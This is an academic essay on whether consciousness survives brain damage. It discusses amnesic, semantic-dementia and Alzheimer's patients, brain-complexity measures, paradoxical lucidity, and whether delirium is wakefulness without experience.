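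R could also tell his own actions from other people's. He laughed and jerked when an experimenter tickled his feet, but not when he tickled them himself. In another test, he moved a box across a screen with a mouse while the computer took control part of the time. He judged how much control he had as well as healthy people did. In a long interview, he told the researcher, "I'm aware that you're aware that I'm aware," and described himself as a normal person with a bad memory.

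R's knowledge of himself had gaps, however. He could not smell but insisted that he could. He failed to detect a lemon while blindfolded, but when the researchers took the blindfold off, he said he could smell it and added, "I guess sight makes things easier." He knew his memory was poor but seemed not to grasp how poor. He appears to have had anosognosia for his inability to smell and something closer to indifference about his memory.

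R also rated himself as introverted, as he had been before his illness, although his mother, his sister and the researchers found him outgoing. Philippi and colleagues think his amnesia stopped him from updating his self-image. But KC updated his, even though his amnesia was at least as severe. R's frontal damage may matter more, since the same team had found that damage to the right medial prefrontal cortex removes people's usual advantage in remembering information about themselves.

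Critics have pointed to small islands of tissue that survived in R's left insula and cingulate. Philippi and colleagues reply that the islands look abnormal on scans, and that activity in the largest does not rise and fall with activity in the regions it normally works with. An earlier experiment also suggests that R felt his heartbeat through his skin, and that the remaining tissue was not enough without it. When a drug made his heart pound, he could feel it until the researchers numbed his skin, whereas healthy people could still feel theirs after numbing.

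The feelings that survive brain damage seem to include more than awareness of the heartbeat. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, report that a patient with damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala still had emotional awareness of pain. Philippi and colleagues mention another patient who had completely lost the insula on both sides and was still sentient and self-aware.

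These cases make it very unlikely that feeling or self-awareness in general requires the insula. They are also evidence against the broad claim in *Neurodegenerative disorders of the human frontal lobes* that the sense of self depends on key parts of the frontal cortex, though R's left frontal lobe was less badly damaged than his right. They provide little evidence about the ability to notice one's own errors. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* links that ability to the anterior cingulate, and none of these tests measured how often R caught his own mistakes.

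Other brain regions may have taken over in the decades since R's illness, but his carers thought his basic self-awareness was intact within two weeks, which leaves little time for such a change. Philippi and colleagues add that if other regions could take over, the lost ones were not necessary for self-awareness. That is right, but R's case doesn't show that consciousness is possible without self-awareness, because he still had most of his.

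### What experience requires

Experience does not require reflective self-knowledge. People with bvFTD can be wrong about nearly every important change in themselves and still feel that their soup is too hot. These patients keep some self-knowledge, even if it describes who they used to be, so their cases alone show only that experience doesn't require *accurate* self-knowledge. Other cases support the broader claim. A pianist can hear every note without thinking about herself, and dogs seem to perceive a great deal while reflecting on themselves very little, if at all.

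A higher-order theorist can accept all of this. The theory requires a person to represent an experience as her own, but the "I" in "I am seeing red" need not include anything about her character, past or health. A woman who wakes in hospital with no idea who she is can still think "I'm thirsty". In Rosenthal's version, these higher-order thoughts are also automatic and usually unconscious, so a patient could have many of them and still describe himself very poorly. Philippi and colleagues hold a similar view about what they call core self-awareness, an elementary form that R had kept. It operates before attention, and they think sentience requires it.

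This is a fair reply, because most higher-order theorists never claimed that consciousness requires insight. But it means that studying patients with poor insight can't test the theory, and it is hard to say who could be studied instead. Mirror self-recognition is too demanding a test, since babies usually can't pass it until they are about 18 months old. The tickling test comes closer, because it measures whether the brain automatically treats a touch as self-produced. Yet a person who failed it would probably still feel her own touch and find it more ticklish.

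Schwartz and Cleary mention a man who recollected events but did not feel that the memories were his. He looks like a better counterexample, because he had an experience without the usual sense that it belonged to him. The theorist can answer that the man still knew he was the one recollecting, and doubted only that he had lived through the event.

People can still monitor themselves unreflectively when they judge their own performance inaccurately. *Self-awareness in Dementia* describes people who are poor at judging how well they are doing on a task but still react emotionally to it, persist longer when they are succeeding, and spend more time studying what they find hard to remember. This supports the idea that a simpler kind of self-representation underlies the reflective kind, but it doesn't show that experience depends on the simpler kind.

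To test that, theorists would have to identify a sign of minimal self-representation that can be measured without asking people what they experience. Researchers could then check whether the sign disappears when experience does, as someone falls asleep or goes under an anaesthetic. Reports alone will not be enough, because anyone who can say "I feel something" is already representing the feeling as her own.

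## When several capacities are lost together

KC lost his memory for events but kept his concepts. DC could name only 11 of 64 drawings but still reasoned very well. The young woman whose frontal lobes had shrunk massively failed executive tests, but her memory for words was superior. All three were conscious, so consciousness doesn't seem to require any particular one of these capacities. But each patient kept at least one capacity that another had lost, so consciousness may still require at least one of them.

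### The joint-necessity objection

The table simplifies the evidence by treating each loss as complete.

| | Episodic memory | Conceptual knowledge | Executive function | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe amnesia | Lost | Kept | Kept | Yes |
| Semantic dementia | Kept | Lost | Kept | Yes |
| Frontal lobe damage | Kept | Kept | Lost | Yes |
| All of these together | Lost | Lost | Lost | Unknown |

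The three known results fit equally well with the views that consciousness requires none of these capacities, at least one of them, or at least two. A conscious person who had lost two of the capacities would refute the view that at least two are required, but only a conscious person who had lost all three would refute the view that at least one is.

The gap widens as the list of capacities grows. Adding working memory and metacognition brings the total to five, which gives 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations of kept and lost capacities. Healthy people and patients with a single loss cover only six of them.

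Some theories give a reason to take the objection seriously. A supporter of workspace theory could say that memory, reasoning and planning are among the systems that share information, and that a person can lose any one of them and stay conscious as long as enough others remain. The memory theory of Budson and colleagues also allows one kind of memory to fail while the rest support consciousness. Without such a reason, the objection is much weaker, because a critic could add another capacity to the list after each new patient.

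### An artist who lost her past and much of her general knowledge

LSJ was a professional illustrator who had drawn covers for the *New Yorker*. She also played the viola, flew her own planes and read a lot of American history. In 2007, when she was 57, herpes encephalitis destroyed almost all of her hippocampus on both sides and the tip of her left temporal lobe. In *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014) report that they interviewed her about her past for a total of 90 minutes, and she did not recall any specific event. She wasn't sure whether she had ever been married, although she had been for about ten years.

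She had also lost much of what she knew about the world. The researchers gave her each test twice and compared her with people of similar age and education. For the questions about paintings and classical music, they chose people with training like hers.

| Task (maximum score) | LSJ, first and second attempts | Average of comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the company behind a logo (61) | 6 and 5 | 45 |
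| Naming the occasion for a well-known tune (20) | 4 and 7 | 18 |
| Basic questions about sport (55) | 16 and 18 | 50 |
| Naming the painter of a famous work (63) | 1 and 2 | 45 |
| Naming the composer of a classical piece (61) | 0 and 0 | 26 |
| Questions about US history and government (46) | 18.5 and 19.5 | 42 |

Some of this knowledge probably survived. When LSJ could choose from three answers, she got 31 and 32 of the 55 sports questions right, where guessing would give about 18. But she did no better than chance at choosing composers.

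LSJ was obviously conscious. Gregory and colleagues describe her as cheerful and talkative, especially about art, music and flying. She made new drawings and word puzzles, sight-read unfamiliar music, and improvised on the viola with feeling.

Her case makes it very unlikely that consciousness requires either memories of one's own life or a broad knowledge of facts. It doesn't show that a person can be conscious after losing both episodic memory and concepts, because she kept most of her concepts. Her IQ was 92, her vocabulary was average, and she could name everyday objects about as well as some healthy people. She could probably have said what a baseball was, but not how many innings there are in a game. People with severe semantic dementia have lost much more of their knowledge of what things are.

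Other patients described earlier had different combinations of losses. Patient R was severely amnesic and had lost much of his medial prefrontal cortex, yet he could joke about his sense of smell. FM had severe semantic dementia and also remembered little of a figure that she could copy well. Many people with bvFTD have poor episodic memory and executive function, but those whom O'Callaghan and colleagues tested could still say what they had been thinking. These cases make it less plausible that consciousness requires any two of the three capacities to work well. However, each patient kept enough of at least one capacity to cooperate with the researchers.

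### Severe dementia

Frontotemporal dementia and semantic dementia cause more of these combined losses as they spread. Friedman and colleagues argue that higher-order theories wrongly predict that people with moderate frontotemporal dementia become unconscious. Patients who still talk and respond to other people are surely conscious, but Friedman and colleagues offer no measurements, and their argument does not cover the last stage of the disease.

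Severe Alzheimer's disease is a better-studied comparison, although researchers know little about awareness there too. The disease damages episodic memory, conceptual knowledge, language, attention and executive function. People who live with it for ten years spend an average of about four years in the severe stage. At that stage, they often do not recognise their relatives and seem not to know where they are.

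Huntley, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Alzheimer's disease as a disorder of consciousness*, arrange awareness in levels. The higher levels include insight into one's illness and reliving one's past. At the lowest level, a person might feel hot without knowing why or reflecting on it. Higher-level awareness begins to fail while Alzheimer's disease is still mild, and up to 80% of people with the disease lack some insight into it. Basic sensory awareness lasts much longer. People with mild or moderate disease almost certainly still have it, because they can say what they feel.

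People with severe disease often can't give reliable answers, so researchers have to look for other signs of awareness. Huntley and colleagues cite eight studies of facial expressions, body language and physiological responses to pleasant and unpleasant things, including touch and music. The findings suggest that these people still register what is happening to them. Care staff can also use observational tools such as AwareCare to look for awareness in residents with severe dementia.

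These signs are reasonable evidence of consciousness, but they are hard to use in answering the joint-necessity objection. A woman can grimace at a bitter taste with almost no memory or knowledge, but the grimace might be a reflex. If she smiles at a song from her wedding and ignores similar songs, a reflex is a much poorer explanation, but she has evidently kept some memory of the song. The responses that are the most convincing evidence of experience therefore also tend to show that some of the capacities in question have survived.

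People with severe Alzheimer's disease keep some abilities. Huntley and colleagues report that some can still recognise themselves in simple ways, and a review of motor learning found one study that included people with severe disease, in which they could still learn motor skills. So even these patients don't show what happens when every capacity is gone.

Huntley and colleagues call Alzheimer's disease a disorder of consciousness, and they count insight, self-awareness and the reliving of memories as parts of consciousness. A person can lose all of these and still feel cold or enjoy being stroked, so the label does not imply that patients gradually stop having experiences.

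The dementia researchers Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry claim that consciousness survives even extreme damage to the brain. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* (Warren, 2021) also concludes that people with Alzheimer's disease remain conscious. This is very plausible for most patients, but Warren uses "consciousness" and "cognitions" interchangeably. Any surviving memory or thought then counts as consciousness, so the argument can't show whether a person could be conscious without memory or thought.

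### Measuring the brain's response

Some measures of brain activity do not require patients to say or do anything. One is the event-related potential, the brain's electrical response to an event such as a picture or sound. A single response is hard to pick out from the brain's other activity, so researchers average recordings from many trials.

When healthy people consciously see a picture, EEG recordings usually show a negative wave after about 200 milliseconds and a positive wave from about 300 milliseconds. In *Assessing awareness in severe Alzheimer's disease*, Huntley, Bor and colleagues (2023) adapted a test from a study of infants, who can't report what they see either. They showed faces among other patterns for either 33 milliseconds, normally too short for people to see them, or 200 milliseconds. They tested only two people with severe Alzheimer's disease, so the results are only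 suggestive. The longer displays seemed to produce the early wave in these patients, but the later wave may have been weaker than in seven healthy people.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because researchers disagree about what the waves mean. If the early wave reflects experience and the later one access, the patients may have seen the faces but been less able to use the information. Workspace theorists might say instead that the early wave reflects processing that is not yet conscious.

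The later wave, often called the P300, is also a less reliable sign of consciousness than researchers once thought. It tends to be delayed in people with more Alzheimer's pathology, but Friedman and colleagues explain that many researchers now link it to what the brain does after perceiving something. The review *Illuminating consciousness* notes that it has also appeared in people in a coma.

Researchers can also record the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, as they might in akinetic mutism. In a conscious brain, the response is usually widespread and varied. During dreamless sleep or under many anaesthetics, it tends to stay local or be very uniform. The original version of the perturbational complexity index scores the response by how far a computer can compress the recording. For example, a computer can shorten "ABABABAB" to "AB four times", but it can shorten an irregular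 sequence much less. A widespread, varied response is hard to compress, so it gets a high score.

The index has worked well in people with brain injuries. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports scores above the usual cut-off in 11 of 12 people in a minimally conscious state, meaning that they showed slight but definite signs of awareness. Four of 11 people in a vegetative state also scored above the cut-off, and might have been conscious but unable to show it.

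Huntley and colleagues used a newer version of the index to test three people with severe Alzheimer's disease. The patients scored between 16.5 and 22.7, close to a suggested cut-off of about 21. Five of the six healthy people scored between 34 and 45, but the sixth scored 13.2, lower than any of the patients. That person may have briefly fallen asleep, or the pulse may not have stimulated the brain properly. A low score from a single session is therefore poor evidence that someone is unconscious.

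Differences in method could also have lowered the patients' scores or made them hard to compare with the cut-off. The cut-off came from recordings with 19 electrodes, and Huntley and colleagues used 63. They aimed the pulse at the top of the head, whereas the study of brain-injured patients stimulated several places and used each person's highest score. Shrinkage of the cortex can also make it harder for the pulse to produce a response that researchers can analyse.

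### Why a low score may not mean less consciousness

Measures of the complexity of brain activity may be misleading in dementia even when the recordings are good. When a healthy person falls asleep or goes under an anaesthetic, the brain's activity changes but its structure stays the same, so a fall in complexity is good evidence of a change in consciousness. But dementia destroys cells and connections, which could make the brain's activity simpler whether or not consciousness has changed.

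*Neural markers of reduced arousal and consciousness in mild cognitive impairment* (Estarellas, Huntley and Bor, 2024) suggests that this problem is real. People with mild cognitive impairment do worse than expected on cognitive tests but manage their daily lives without much help. The study compared 83 of them with 83 healthy people while they rested with their eyes closed. The average complexity of their brain activity was 0.581, against 0.590 in the healthy group. Drowsiness did not explain the difference, and people with lower complexity tended to score lower on a short cognitive test.

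Estarellas and colleagues interpret this as a reduced level of consciousness. But people with mild cognitive impairment can hold a conversation and describe their memory problems, so it is much more natural to conclude that complexity partly reflects how well the brain processes information. If so, we would expect complexity to be low in severe dementia even if patients still felt pain and pleasure as strongly as anyone.

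Some researchers have used films to look for awareness. When healthy people watch a suspenseful film, activity in their frontal and parietal lobes tends to rise and fall in step across viewers. A similar pattern in an unresponsive patient would suggest that the patient is following the plot. Huntley and colleagues showed an episode of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents* to one person with severe Alzheimer's disease. The episode produced activity in the patient's frontal and parietal lobes, but this activity was not in step with that of healthy viewers.

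In *Investigating covert awareness in individuals with Alzheimer’s Disease using functional near‐infrared spectroscopy*, Gupta, Kolisnyk and colleagues (2025) used a similar test with nine people whose disease was only mild or moderate. Only one showed any synchrony with the healthy viewers. People at this stage are almost certainly conscious, so the test evidently misses many conscious people. Someone who has forgotten the previous scene may lose track of the plot but still see the actors and hear the music.

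A positive result on this test would be much more informative than a negative one, because it is hard to see how an unconscious brain could follow a story. But following a story requires memory and concepts, so a patient who passed would not be an example of consciousness without them.

Measures of complexity avoid this problem because the patient doesn't need to understand anything. They could be very useful if researchers first tested them in people with moderate dementia who can still describe their experiences, then followed the same people as the disease progressed. According to the review *Multimodal Assessment of Consciousness with Brain-Computer Interfaces and Artificial Intelligence*, most evidence for electrical measures of consciousness currently comes from sudden brain injuries and does not validate them for degenerative diseases. A high score also would not show that a patient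 is aware of the room, since people score highly while dreaming and the patient might be hallucinating.

### Unexpected lucid episodes

Some people with severe dementia unexpectedly become clear-headed for a short time. A woman who has barely spoken for months might greet her son by name and ask about his work. Researchers call this paradoxical lucidity, or terminal lucidity when it happens shortly before death.

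*Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity* (Kim, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) found that 294 of 538 current and former family carers said they had seen an episode of unexpected lucidity. Most episodes happened in the late stages of dementia, and 71% lasted less than half an hour. Only 10% came in the last week of life, so most were not a sign that death was very near.

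These carers relied on memory, sometimes of events long past. *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia* (Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues, 2025) instead asked carers to keep a log. The patients had a life expectancy of less than a year. Carers reported lucid episodes in 93 of 151 patients and described 267 events that fitted reality. In about two thirds of these events, the patient seemed to understand what was going on, and in about a third, old memories returned.

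The true proportion may be lower. Only about one in ten eligible patients took part, and carers who had already seen an episode may have been more willing to join. Alertness also varies from hour to hour in dementia, so some of the episodes may have been ordinary good moments that a hopeful relative remembered. But this probably doesn't explain all of them.

Lucid episodes make severe dementia a weaker test of whether consciousness can survive the loss of all these capacities together. If a woman suddenly remembers her son's job, the disease had not destroyed that memory, even though she seemed to have lost it. A patient who appears to have lost every capacity may therefore still have some of them in a form she usually can't use.

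We also can't tell from the episodes whether the patient was conscious beforehand. She may have been having experiences all along and only regained the ability to think clearly and talk about them. Or she may have become more conscious as her brain began to work better. Her son would see much the same change in her behaviour either way.

### The vegetative state and delirium

Huntley and colleagues report that people with dementia very rarely meet the criteria for a vegetative state. Unlike people in that state, most people with severe dementia still respond to things like touch and music. Even in a vegetative state, some people can change their brain activity when asked to, so they may be conscious too.

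Budson and colleagues propose that delirium, a state of sudden confusion that often accompanies infections or follows surgery, is wakefulness without consciousness. Delirious people may run, eat or undress, but they can't carry through a coherent train of thought. Budson and colleagues say that delirious people form no episodic memories and achieve only simple goals, such as undressing when hot, and infer that they act without conscious awareness or control.

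Budson and colleagues extend the proposal to late dementia. Many people with dementia become more confused in the evening, and the researchers regard most of these episodes as temporary delirium. As the disease spreads through the cortex, people spend more time in this state and have few lucid periods. If the proposal is right, losing enough capacities together eventually takes away consciousness, much as the joint-necessity objection suggests.

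The best evidence against the proposal comes from people who have recovered from delirium. *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care* (Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 77 of them at four German hospitals. Sixty-six remembered feeling confused, 52 had been anxious or afraid, and 46 recalled seeing things that were not there or having dream-like experiences. One described rain running down the walls and a very large tadpole that came in with the water and ate the plants. Another had believed the staff were murderers in a fake hospital.

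These patients seem to remember having experiences, often terrifying ones. Of the 29 the researchers interviewed again three months later, ten were still distressed by what had happened or afraid it would happen again. It is hard to believe that so many people felt nothing during the time they described.

Budson and colleagues could reply that delirium comes and goes, so the patients may be remembering moments when they were partly lucid. The patients may also have pieced together some memories afterwards. The study excluded people with severe dementia and included only six whose delirium had mainly made them quiet and slow, so it provides less evidence about those groups. Tietgen and colleagues also state that about a third of the patients could not recall the delirium, which doesn't match their main figure. They may have meant the 28 patients who gave no detailed description.

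Some patients do forget their delirium. *A proposal for a new concept in psychiatric phenomenology*, a paper on a dream-like state in another form of dementia, attributes poor recall of delirium to impaired consciousness. But delirium also disrupts attention and memory, so patients could forget experiences they really had, as people do after taking midazolam.

The proposal also relies too heavily on control. A delirious man who pulls out his drip because he thinks it is a snake has badly misunderstood his situation and may be unable to stop himself. That is no reason to doubt that he sees a snake and is afraid of it. Dreams are often confused, outside our control and quickly forgotten, but we still have experiences in them.

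So delirium in late dementia is not good evidence that patients have become unconscious. Finding out what they do experience is harder, because they rarely recover well enough to say. During a lucid episode, a carer might be able to ask what the patient remembers of the last hour. Researchers could use the same check after a patient recovers from akinetic mutism.
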